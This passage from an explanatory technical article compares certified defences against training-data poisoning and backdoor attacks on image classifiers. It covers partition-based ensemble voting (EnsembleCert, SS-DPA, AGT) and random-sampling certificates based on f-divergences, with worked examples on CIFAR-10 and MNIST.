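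On CIFAR-10, all three kinds of certificate substantially strengthened ensembles with a small or moderate number of parts. The advantage disappeared as the number of parts grew, because one changed label can often change the prediction of a model trained on very little data. Having few parts also suits AGT because its bounds need large batches, and dividing CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves only 50 images in each.

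EnsembleCert's main result uses kernel regression. On CIFAR-10, it covered a median of 219 changed labels with ten parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, it covered 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. An owner can therefore get a useful certificate without training hundreds of models.

SS-DPA reached higher certificates, covering 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and 485 on MNIST with 1,200. Its figures also meet a stricter standard, because they apply to half of all test images, while EnsembleCert's apply to half of the images that the ensemble classifies correctly. The improvement from 173 to 219 shows that using fewer parts helped with one type of model, but a different type of model with many parts did better.

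Combining the methods could also cover attackers who alter every example slightly and replace a few completely. Suppose AGT proves that 700 of 1,000 models will vote "cat" despite any small changes. Even if the other 300 all vote "dog", the attacker could replace all the data in 199 parts without changing the result. EnsembleCert as published considers only changed labels, but the same counting argument would apply.

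### Voting over random samples

Other defences replace the fixed parts with random samples of the training data. The owner can't train a model on every possible sample, so these methods estimate the vote from a limited number of models. Their certificates therefore have a small chance of being wrong, and the expected number of errors grows with the number of queries. In results that Wang, Levine and Feizi cite, two such methods certified less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images against ten poisoned examples, with an error rate of 0.1%, while DPA certified more than 46% with no chance of error.

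An advantage of random sampling is that the owner can add noise to hide small changes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets the owner set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters, how far each example's features and label can move, and how far the test input can move. The attacker can't insert or delete examples. The defence draws a random sample of the training data, adds noise to the sample's features and labels and to the test input, and averages the predictions over many repetitions.

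The certificate depends on how much the attacker can change the distribution of these noisy samples. An *f-divergence* measures the difference between two probability distributions. The simplest is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. Suppose the attacker alters 50 of 50,000 examples and each model trains on a random sample of 100. About 9.5% of the samples contain an altered example, so no class's average probability can change by more than 9.5 percentage points. If "cat" has 60% and "dog" has 35%, "cat" must still win, because it can't fall below 50.5% and "dog" can't rise above 44.5%.

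Noise strengthens the certificate when the changes are small, because it makes the altered samples harder to recognise. If their distribution then differs from the original by at most 0.5 on this measure, the limit falls from 9.5 points to about 4.8. The certificate can still hold when the attacker alters every example, and so affects every sample, if the noise is large compared with the changes.

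This covers some of the small, widespread changes that partition voting can't, without tracking a weight box through training. But the owner has to train many models on noisy data, and more noise generally makes them less accurate. The certificate applies only to their averaged prediction, so an owner who wants to deploy one ordinary model still needs a training bound.
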